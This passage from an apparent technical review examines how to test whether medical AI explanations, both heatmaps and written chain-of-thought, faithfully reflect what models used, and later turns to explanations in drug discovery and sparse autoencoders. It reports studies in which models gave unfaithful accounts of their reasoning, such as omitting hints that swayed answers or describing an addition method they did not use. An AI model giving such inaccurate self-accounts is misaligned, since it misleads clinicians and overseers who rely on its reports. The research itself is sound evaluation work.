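A heatmap that moves when the film shifts by two pixels is of little use to a clinician. A tester can check for this by making changes that a radiologist would consider irrelevant, such as slightly adjusting the brightness or, for a vision-language model, rewording the question. She then compares the maps from cases in which the model's output hardly changes. Maps of the same film should be much more alike than maps of different patients with the same diagnosis. She can also retrain the model on the same data from a different random starting point and compare the two versions' maps.

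A heatmap that highlighted the lower lungs of every patient would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong for patients whose disease was elsewhere. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a similar problem with MedGemma's answers. Additional training made the answers more consistent across rewordings of a question, but the more consistent versions used the image less. Up to 77.9% of one retrained version's answers stayed the same when it was given only the text.

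An unstable map may still be faithful. Two equally accurate networks can learn to use different features of an image. One might use the white patch and the other the hospital's marker, in which case their maps should differ. The tester can check this by running the deletion test on both. If each map passes on its own network, the networks have learned to use different features and the heatmap method is working.

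### When methods disagree

A team can usually apply several heatmap methods to the same model, and the resulting maps often disagree. One simple way to compare two maps is to count how many of their 10 highest-scoring squares they share. If each map has 100 squares, two unrelated maps will share one of these on average.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tried six attribution methods on MedGemma. One measure was how often a map's brightest point fell inside the region a radiologist had outlined. This happened in up to 51% of cases for maps that multiply attention by gradients, but in 0.3% for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. A radiologist shown only one of these maps would form a very different idea of the model depending on which it was.

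Agreement between methods isn't good evidence either. For every version of MedGemma, four of the six methods gave patch scores that had a negative rank correlation with the size of each patch's effect on the answer. Three of those four start from the same attention weights, so they are likely to share errors.

No level of agreement therefore counts as a pass. The team should run the deletion test on every candidate, choose the best one, and confirm the result on new patients. It should make the choice final before deployment so that users can't pick the map they prefer.

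### Overlap with experts' outlines

The most common test compares a heatmap with an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the finding. *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, defines two of the usual scores. Let A be the region that the heatmap marks and B the region inside the outline:

coverage = |A ∩ B| ÷ |B|

precision = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

Coverage is the share of the outlined region that the map marks, and precision is the share of the marked region that lies inside the outline. A third score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the shared area by the total area of the two regions together. In an invented example, the outline contains 10 squares:

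| Map | Squares marked | Squares inside the outline | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Tight | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The broad map scores higher on coverage, and the tight one on precision and IoU. Which map is better depends on what the radiologist needs it for.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a system that drafts radiology reports, objects to IoU because a model can use the right region without tracing its exact boundary. It prefers a hit rate, and reports 90.2% for chest X-rays and 78.7% for fractures. The objection is fair, but large outlines raise the hit rate of even a poor map. If an outline covers 40% of the image, a random point will land inside it 40% of the time.

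A map should therefore pass only if it matches radiologists' outlines better than it matches simple controls, such as the same outlines moved to another part of the film. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the original MedGemma's attention had a coverage of 3.7% for radiologists' boxes, 4.2% for the same boxes after shifting them, and about 5% for random boxes. They treat such failures as specific to vision-language models because their classifiers passed on a different dataset. But on that dataset, the brightest point of one classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline only 37.5% of the time, less often than in the best MedGemma maps.

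Two older studies found that heatmaps overlap poorly with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. One of them, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021), tested eight methods on public collections of films with pneumothorax and pneumonia. It measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines, how they responded when the model's weights were randomised, and how closely they agreed when a network was retrained or replaced with one of a different design. Every method failed at least one test. Five failed the weight randomisation test on the pneumothorax films, but only two failed it on the pneumonia films, so a method that passed on someone else's model may still fail on a team's own.

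Their overlap measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines coverage with precision. For pneumothorax, the heatmaps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the heatmaps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and a network trained to draw boxes scored 0.596. These two networks had learned from experts' outlines or boxes, while the classifiers behind the heatmaps had learned only from labels. The comparison is a good reason to use a purpose-built network to locate the disease. It can't show whether the heatmaps described the classifiers correctly, because the purpose-built networks don't explain the classifiers.

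Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) added a human comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven methods on 10 conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that they used an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network design. It also reports that two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines, and three others in Vietnam drew their own for comparison. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

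Newer work still finds a gap between heatmaps and radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used 520 findings from CheXpert, the collection Saporta and colleagues used. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the finding's outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%. Across all findings, DenseNet-121's brightest point fell inside the outline for 54.1% in CheXpert but 32.7% in films from two Vietnamese hospitals.

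Vision-language models show a similar pattern. *XBench* (2025) tested seven of them and found that their heatmaps overlapped reasonably well with the regions marked by experts for large, well-defined findings, but much less for small or diffuse ones. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) adjusted the attention maps of eight medical models by comparing each with the map the same model produced when asked for a general description of the image. This adjustment should remove regions that receive attention whatever the question, but the maps still matched the experts' regions poorly.

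### The Hyderabad audit

Many findings have a usual place on an X-ray, so a heatmap can score well on overlap without using the image. A pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) normally collects at the bottom of the chest, and an enlarged heart is near the middle. DenseNet-121 located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital, but a dot in the same place on every X-ray might have done nearly as well.

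Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested for this directly in an audit accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. They compared regions marked by radiologists with heatmaps from three medical vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5) and a general one (LLaVA-1.5). According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the researchers used three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. They also built simple anatomical templates from averaged data and scored these as if they were heatmaps.

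MAIRA-2 had the best overlap, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models. But in typical cases, where the finding was in roughly its usual place, none of the models beat the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed film-specific localisation only in atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average.

Invented numbers show why the split matters. Suppose 100 patients have an effusion, 80 in the usual place and 20 elsewhere:

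| | Typical (80) | Atypical (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template inside the outline | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Heatmap inside the outline | 70 | 11 | 81 |

The heatmap's overall hit rate is 81%, compared with 74% for a template that never uses the film. The whole difference comes from 20 patients. A hospital that reported only the overall figure could credit a heatmap for hits that general knowledge of anatomy would produce without the film.

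When the disease is in its usual place, a model that locates it perfectly from the film and one that always marks the average location will highlight the same region, so the typical cases don't prove that the models ignored the film. The atypical cases are more informative, but they favor the heatmaps, because they are by definition the cases where the template does badly. Even a vague heatmap that covered most of the chest might beat the template. Heatmaps from other patients with the same finding would be a useful second control, since they are equally vague but come from different films.

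The New Indian Express reports that overlap also fell when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That would fit the results for typical cases, because the diagnosis alone is enough to predict the usual location. But the diagnosis could also help the models find the abnormality in the image, just as a radiologist who knows she is looking for a small pneumothorax will search the edges of the lungs more carefully and may find it for that reason.

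Two radiologists then judged heatmaps for 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of the overlap ranking. The researchers think this could be because broader maps are more useful to radiologists, who often need to examine the area around an abnormality to see how far it extends. The earlier table shows how the two rankings could differ, since its broad map covers nearly the whole finding but has a lower IoU than its tight map. With only two readers, the preference might not hold for radiologists in general. Neither press report gives the scores, so it isn't clear how large the differences were.

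### What an outline leaves out

A radiologist's outline of the white patch is the same for the note-only model, the adding model and the joint model, even though the note-only model doesn't use the patch. Overlap between a heatmap and that outline measures whether the heatmap locates the disease accurately and, roughly, how plausible a radiologist would find it. It doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful to what the model used. To find that out, a tester has to change the film and run the model again.

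Both tests together are more informative than either one:

| | Removing the marked region changes the answer | Removing it has no more effect than removing a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region is inside the outline | The model probably used the finding | The map is plausible but probably unfaithful |
| Marked region is outside the outline | The model used something the expert didn't outline | The map shows neither the disease nor what the model used |

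The *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a system that ranks chest X-rays by urgency, illustrates the bottom row. Experts accepted 54.3% of the 116 heatmaps they graded but gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the brightest area was on a pacemaker lead or other device. The grades don't show whether the heatmaps were wrong or the system was using the devices. Covering a lead and checking whether the urgency score fell would help settle this.

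Features outside the outline can also be good evidence. A large effusion may push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest. A radiologist asked to outline the effusion will mark the fluid. If a model used the displaced windpipe instead, a faithful heatmap would score badly on overlap even though the model's reason was medically sound.

Even radiologists don't depend entirely on the marked region. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the box around a finding and asked three radiologists to answer again. By the researchers' measure, this changed each radiologist's correct answers 23%, 0% and 34% of the time. The radiologists may have seen parts of the finding outside the box or used other signs, and the cover may have revealed the location. A model that keeps its answer under the same conditions may still have used the film.

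A heatmap can also make a model look worse than it is by understating how much the model uses the region a radiologist marked. In the original MedGemma, the radiologist's box contained only 8.7% of the attention but 14.8% of the effect that Sadanandan and Behzadan measured by hiding patches.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) first checks whether the region an expert outlined has a causal effect on the model's answer, and scores heatmaps only on the cases that pass. In those cases, a heatmap that misses the region has missed something the model used, so overlap is better evidence of faithfulness. However, the filter discards cases in which the model relied on something else, which are the ones an auditor looking for shortcuts needs most.

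## Checking written explanations against the model

A radiologist can check a written explanation against the film, but this doesn't show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Language models learn from medical text that certain findings usually go with certain diagnoses, so they can cite correct clinical signs that played no part in the answer. When a model cites such signs without having received a film, this is called a mirage.

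Written explanations need their own tests. A tester can edit a decisive detail in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. She can also change the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the change in the input. Or she can split the explanation into single claims and check each against the model's behaviour.

### Editing the reasoning

If a model really reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes, then changing a decisive step should change the answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, built a test on this idea called CoT-Mediate. One of the models they tested, LLaVA-Med, wrote "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image", the cardiac silhouette being the outline of the heart. The question and edits below are invented, but the steps follow their method:

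1. The model receives the film and the question "Is the heart enlarged?" It writes the sentence above and answers yes.
2. A second language model changes one clinical detail: "The cardiac silhouette appears to be normal in the image." It also records the answer that someone who read only this sentence would give, which is no.
3. The second model then rewords the original without changing its meaning: "The outline of the heart looks enlarged on this film." The answer should still be yes.
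4. The tester runs the first model three more times on the same film and question. Each time she puts one version of the sentence where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model writes only the answer.
5. If the edited sentence produces a no and the other two produce a yes, the answer followed the content of the reasoning. If all three produce a yes, the answer didn't depend on that detail. If the reworded sentence produces a no, the model is sensitive to wording, and the edit proves little.

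Bhowal and colleagues ran the test on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 questions for each model from the radiology set VQA-RAD. Their main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that had a fixed choice of answers, mostly yes or no. LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied in 73.5% of eligible cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. Rewording changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's.

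The result depended heavily on how the edited text reached the model. When the researchers put the same text in the prompt under the label "Evidence", LLaVA-Med followed it 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. When they labelled it "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med followed it only 16.0% of the time. A tester who pasted edited reasoning into a new prompt could wrongly conclude that LLaVA-Med almost ignores what it writes, so anyone who reports how often a model follows edited reasoning should also say how they gave it the edited text.

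An overall score can also hide a dangerous weakness. Edits that changed whether a finding was present altered the answer as expected in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. Edits that swapped left and right did so in only 17.2% and 47.4% of cases. The left-right figures come from 29 and 38 questions, and no radiologist checked the answers that the second language model recorded as implied. But if the figures are accurate, a doctor shouldn't assume that the side named in the reasoning is the side the answer is based on.

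The evidence from Bhowal and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that someone who reads the reasoning of a high-scoring model "is reading the thing that produced the answer". LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words and often came close to stating the answer, so a model that answers no after reading "the heart is normal" has shown little more than reading comprehension. LLaVA-Med also tended to ignore the requested layout, so the researchers had to separate its answer from its justification afterwards. Wherever the answer came first, the justification can't have influenced it.

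The test also covers only the step from the written explanation to the answer, so the note-only model could pass perfectly even though the film affects neither. The model would write "consolidation" because of the fever, and if a tester changed this to "no consolidation", its answer might well change too.

A high score may be a bad sign, because the edited text usually contradicts the film. A model given a film of an enlarged heart should keep its answer when the text calls the heart normal. The film did prevent some changes in MedGemma's answers. When Bhowal and colleagues supplied the edited text as evidence, the model changed 55.9% of its answers with the film and 68.3% with a plain grey image in its place.

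A low score is ambiguous too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the model's answer, because the model can reach 12 by another route. They also warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the model's response is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Blank images cause the same problem in tests of whether a model uses the film.

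### Changing the input

Reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something important. A tester can look for omissions by changing the input. Suppose the pneumonia system answers no for a patient, and the tester adds "family doctor suspects pneumonia" to the note. If the answer becomes yes but the new explanation describes only faint consolidation, it has left out the family doctor's suspicion, which changed the answer.

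This kind of omission can show up only in cases where the answer changes. The tester should also check cases where the answer stays the same, because a model could otherwise pass by listing everything in the note as a reason.

Language models' explanations have often left out what influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion swayed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

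Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, applied the idea to whole modalities. They gave vision-language models one of two inputs and asked each model to answer, to predict its answer with both inputs, and to say whether the one it had was enough. They then supplied the missing input and compared the new answer with the earlier responses. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four non-medical tasks. The table gives the median across models and both choices of missing input.

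| Task | The two inputs | Answers the models predicted would change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Finding the maximum flow through a network | The same problem as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Answering questions about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Deciding whether a function is odd or even | The same problem as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% |

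Each model was tested on each task with each of the two inputs removed in turn, for a total of 80 settings. More answers changed than the model had predicted in 78 settings, and none changed in the other two.

The gap in the table probably makes the models' self-knowledge look worse than it is. Suppose a model has only the poster, and there is a 30% chance that it will keep its current answer after reading the plot. Ten other answers each have a 7% chance of replacing it. The current answer is the best single prediction, so a model that estimated these probabilities perfectly would predict no change every time and be wrong 70% of the time. The instructions also contributed to the gap, because they told models that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that line for two of the models raised the predicted changes on film genres from 10.3%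 to 32.0%, which was still too low.

The statements about whether the input was enough are a fairer test because they don't require the model to guess the new answer. In a film genre task, when a model reported that its input was insufficient, its answer changed in 77.6% of cases once it had both inputs. But it had given this warning for only 13.9% of the inputs whose answers changed. If the same pattern held in a hospital, a doctor should take such a warning seriously but should not be reassured by its absence.

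Models also gave poor descriptions of how they had used the inputs they already had. Given both the plot and the poster, they reported that neither alone would have been enough for 14.3% of films. When the researchers ran each input separately, neither was enough for 38.0% of films.

For each driving question, people had marked which camera showed the evidence for the answer. When a model's explanation credited one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. When the researchers worked out from the model's behaviour which single set would reproduce its answer, that set contained the evidence only 86.9% of the time. The models seem to have been better at describing where a sensible driver would look than at describing what their own answers depended on. With only 55 questions, this is just a hint, but one would expect this pattern from explanations that are plausible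 but unfaithful.

### Checking one claim at a time

An explanation can contain both correct and incorrect claims, so a doctor learns little from a single score for the whole text. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) broke explanations into separate claims. One model predicted whether a person with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Shapley values estimated how much each of six modalities contributed to the prediction, and a separate language model, the narrator, turned the result into a short report for a memory clinic.

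The study used 307 people who had undergone every test. Kamalov hid each possible combination of four costly modalities (MRI, amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid and a genetic test) and later restored them to see what changed. These invented sentences show how the checks work:

| Claim in the report | Check |
|---|---|
| "The amyloid scan is reassuring." | Did the model receive an amyloid scan for this patient? |
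| "Her poor memory scores raise the risk." | Did the attribution for memory scores push the prediction up? |
| "A spinal fluid test would not change this assessment." | Does the predicted probability move by less than 0.10 when the model receives the result? |

Some errors were present before the narrator wrote anything. Across five ways of handling missing tests, 12% to 23% of the credit went to tests the model had not received. Most of these methods fill the gap with a substitute, such as the average patient's result, and the Shapley calculation gives credit to that substitute. Some of this credit may be legitimate, because the absence of a test can carry information about a patient. The figure also depends on the point of comparison. When Kamalov filled gaps with average values, the misplaced credit was 17.8% measured against a sample of real patients. It was exactly zero measured against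 the average patient, because the substitutes were then identical to the values they were compared with.

Four narrators wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the people. Three were small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompt didn't state which tests were missing, the open models acknowledged a missing test 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88% and cut the share of claims that cited an absent test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. It also led the smallest narrators to report some tests as missing that the patient had had. A template with a fixed field for missing tests, which the narrator could fill with "none", stopped this.

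Claims about which test to order next were much less accurate. The open models were right in only 27% to 41% of cases, depending on the prompt. Kamalov then added a loop that returned each failed claim to the narrator with the reason and asked for a revision, up to three times. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because the narrator received the reason for each failure, these figures show that it can correct its text, not that it can judge the value of a test. Even 69% is lower than the roughly 74% that the open models would have scored by always writing "no difference", since across all the prompts the missing test would have moved the prediction by 0.10 or more in only about 26% of their claims.

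The loop also needs the result of the missing test, which a clinic doesn't have for a real patient. The loop could instead run the model once with a plausible positive result and once with a plausible negative one, and report how much each would change the prediction. Kamalov recommends either rerunning the model to generate such statements or leaving them out.

The claim-by-claim method relies on software to find the claims first, which is a weakness. A language model drafted annotations for 50 of the reports, and a memory-clinic physician confirmed them. In 27 reports, the annotations recorded at least one claim with the wrong direction or a wrong fact about the patient. The automatic checker flagged none of these errors. It searched for single sentences that stated a direction, but the reports often conveyed direction through a heading such as "factors raising the risk". A language-model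 judge later found that 86% to 88% of the open models' claims about direction were correct, and that the correction loop made no real difference. A team that uses this method should therefore plant some known errors and count how many the checker catches.

A claim about direction can match the attributions and still be wrong about the model, because the attributions may be wrong. The attributions therefore need testing first, in the same way as heatmaps.

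### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model works. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 do so.

Their main argument is that a transformer does many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so the text can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. In earlier work, researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with something like a memorised table. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

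Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if it discloses everything relevant that caused the answer. They distinguish faithful chains from causal ones, in which changing the steps changes the answer. Bhowal and colleagues' test can show that a chain is causal, but a causal chain may still omit a relevant cause, such as the family doctor's suspicion.

Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any ordinary-language account of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half the chains of thought that failed one test for not mentioning a hint passed other tests of faithfulness. They are right that an omission isn't always a fault, but whether it matters depends on what the reader uses the explanation for. A doctor who wants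 an independent opinion on the film needs to know if the model copied someone else's.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a different question, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of cases, including patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. They then found a similar case in the same data, differing in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

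gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, for example, the gain would be 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, or 27%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. A clinician reading an explanation for one patient can't tell whether it is one of these.

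The two papers are compatible, and Noah Siegel is an author of both. An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without describing the model's computation, even if it makes a false claim about the inputs. Suppose the note-only model diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with a white patch, a fever and a cough. According to its explanation, the diagnosis required both the patch and the symptoms. Without that explanation, a reader predicting the model's answers for three similar patients assumes they will get the same answer as the first patient.

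| Similar patient | Model's answer | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch only | No | Yes | No |
| Fever and cough only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | Yes | No |

The explanation raises her accuracy from one in three to two in three. This removes half of her errors, a gain of 50%, which is higher than any model achieved in the study. But the explanation's claim about the film is false, and it misleads her about the patient with the clear film, for whom a second reading would matter most.

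The gain also depends on which similar patients the tester chooses. If the patients differed only in their symptoms, the test would not expose the false claim. Mayne and colleagues used only text, so their result can't show whether multimodal models correctly explain the role of an image. A team that adapts their method should include pairs of patients with the same note but different images.

### Learning from radiologists' reasoning

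Most medical vision-language models learn from images paired with labels or finished reports, which leave out how the radiologist reached her conclusion. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded this reasoning by asking 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to think aloud while reading chest X-rays and to drag a cursor over the areas they were considering. The collection has 103,592 reasoning traces for 50,312 X-rays. Sharma and colleagues make clear that the cursor tracks record where radiologists chose to point, not where they looked. The tracks may therefore miss places that a radiologist looked at without thinking about it.

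Three other radiologists, who didn't know the source of each text, scored human and AI reasoning for 300 films on a scale from 1 to 5. The human reasoning averaged 4.81, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gaps were widest in factual accuracy and in placing findings correctly.

Sharma and colleagues report that training on the traces made a model better at classifying disease, describing changes over time and expressing uncertainty. Giving a model the cursor tracks as a hint also helped it recover missed findings and invent fewer. Such training could therefore fix many of the faults in the text, including invented devices, findings on the wrong side and unwarranted confidence. It may also lead a model to use the film more, if the model needs the film to predict the radiologist's words.

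Training a model on radiologists' explanations doesn't ensure that its own explanations describe how it reached its answer. The training rewards the model for writing what a radiologist would have written, regardless of how it arrives at the words. A model that uses only the clinical note could learn to write that it had checked the lung bases and found a hazy area on the right, because radiologists often say this about patients with a fever and a cough. Its explanation would read more like an expert's but be just as unfaithful, and a doctor would find the problem harder to spot.

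The blinded scores can't detect this, because the radiologists compared the text with the film and not with the model's behaviour. One of their four scores, "causal support", measured whether the conclusion followed from the findings in the text, which it can do even when the reasoning had no effect on the answer. To find out whether training made the explanations more faithful, a developer would need to test the model before and after training by swapping the films and editing the reasoning, then compare the results.

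## Using explanations as evidence in scientific research

Researchers looking for new findings can use less reliable explanations than clinicians can, because they have time to test them. They may also want the explanation more than the prediction. For example, a model that predicts which compounds kill a bacterium gives a chemist a list of compounds to buy. If an explanation also identifies the part of the molecule responsible, the chemist can design compounds that nobody has made.

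Explanations can be a useful source of hypotheses even if most of those hypotheses are wrong. If experiments confirm one in ten hypotheses drawn from explanations, but only one in a hundred of those a researcher would otherwise have tried, using the explanations saves her a lot of work. Even an unfaithful explanation may suggest a true hypothesis, but the model's accuracy is then not evidence for that hypothesis, because the model's predictions were based on something else.

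### From attribution to finding

Suppose an invented model combines a microscope slide of a tumour with measurements of its gene activity to predict whether a patient will respond to a drug. Its attributions highlight immune cells at the tumour's edge. Turning this into a finding takes four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about patients, not about the model: "At the same stage of cancer, patients with more immune cells at the tumour's edge respond more often." Say which result would refute it.
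2. Test the attribution against the model, as one would test a heatmap, then rule out shortcuts and batch effects. A batch effect is a difference that comes from when, where or how people collected and processed the samples.
3. Fix the method of counting cells, then test the hypothesis on patients from other hospitals whose data played no part in training the model or choosing the hypothesis.
4. Intervene in an experiment. For example, remove these immune cells from some mice with tumours but not from others, and compare how the two groups respond to the drug.

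Batch effects can be mistaken for biological differences. Suppose two hospitals supply 100 patients each, and the highlighted pattern appears in 62% of patients who responded and 38% of those who didn't. At the first hospital, 70 patients responded, and the pattern appears in 80% of both responders and non-responders. At the second, 30 responded, and the pattern appears in 20% of both groups. The pattern therefore has no relation to response within either hospital. The overall difference may arise because the first hospital stains its slides darker and treats healthier patients.

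In multimodal data, the pattern of missing inputs can contain a hidden batch effect. In *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a review of cancer research, Muneer, Waqas and colleagues (2026) distinguish matched data, where every patient has every modality, from unmatched data, where one group of patients may have only gene activity and another only slides. With unmatched data, the presence of a modality reveals which group a patient came from, so the model's attributions may point to gene activity when the real cause is a difference between hospitals.

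Some claims don't need to be tested by intervention. A blood test can be useful for diagnosis even if what it measures doesn't cause the disease, so good results in enough new patients would be sufficient. Astronomers can't intervene on a galaxy, so they have to rely on other instruments and simulations.

### A structural class of antibiotics

The best-known case to go through all four steps is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, by Wong, Zheng and colleagues, which *Nature* published online in December 2023 and in print in 2024. The model's only input was a molecule's structure, so it was not multimodal.

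The researchers first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections, and found that 512 stopped the bacterium from growing. They also measured how toxic the compounds were to human liver, muscle and lung cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. They then used the networks to score 12,076,365 further compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity.

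For compounds that scored well on both, they looked for a rationale, a small connected part of the molecule that the model still scores as active by itself. Trying every part would take too long, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which trims the molecule step by step and concentrates on the trims that have kept the score high. This is a removal test, and it has the same weakness as the tests on X-rays, since the fragment may be unlike any molecule the model was trained on.

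The researchers treated compounds that shared a rationale as a candidate structural class. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the active ones were concentrated in the candidate classes. Two compounds from one class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and reduced the number of these bacteria about tenfold in mice with skin or thigh infections.

The best evidence for the explanations is that active compounds were concentrated in the candidate classes, because this compares compounds that fit a rationale with others that don't. The mouse experiments are better evidence that the compounds work, but they don't show that the model correctly identified which part of the molecule matters. To test that, a chemist would have to alter the part and measure whether the activity disappears.

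The explanations also didn't reveal how the compounds kill bacteria. Laboratory experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, but the rationales contain no information about membranes. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, blurs the distinction between explaining a model's prediction and explaining a drug's mechanism. It calls the work a significant advance over the earlier discovery of the antibiotic halicin, which it says lacked a mechanistic explanation. Halicin's discoverers had no explanation of the model's prediction, but they investigated the drug's mechanism in the laboratory and also traced it to the membrane gradient. A black-box model can therefore lead to a new antibiotic too, and the case for rationales is that they point to whole classes of compounds instead of one compound at a time.

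### Sparse autoencoders

Rationales point to parts of the input, while a sparse autoencoder looks for patterns in a model's internal numbers. These numbers are hard to read individually because each one usually helps represent several things.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Here the input is x, the list of internal numbers that the model has computed for one piece of data, such as a patch of a slide. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

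z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b and c to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each position in z is called a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt list.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If W₁ takes the dot product of x with each pattern, and b and c are zero, the features score 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third feature, which has the highest score, and reconstructs x as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This feature accounts for both numbers but could not be identified from either one alone.

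Real sparse autoencoders are far larger. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one that turns 2,560 internal numbers from a protein model into 16,384 features, 64 of which are active for each amino acid. In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) turns 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features and treats each as possibly representing something visible in the tissue. It limits the number of active features with a penalty on the total size of the feature values instead of TopK.

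A sparse autoencoder's features are easier to work with if a few of them account for most of the model's performance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on downstream tasks. But the autoencoder never reconstructs the model's internal representation perfectly, and a prediction may depend on what it left out.

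### Features that match known biology

Features are identified only by number, so researchers name them by looking at the inputs that activate them most, often with a language model's help, or by comparing them with a database. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that folds proteins, compared the model's features with the annotations of 100,000 proteins. It named a feature only if the feature predicted an annotation in new proteins better than an untrained set of features of the same size did. In one version of the model, 13.7% of the features got a name, compared with 1.1% of the untrained ones. Most of the model's named features detected a known family of proteins or a part that family members share. The unnamed features could represent unknown biology, known biology missing from the database, or nothing.

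The untrained comparison matters because biological databases are so large that many patterns match something in them. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64% of the features had a statistically significant match to a known biological function, but so did about 34% of the model's raw internal numbers.

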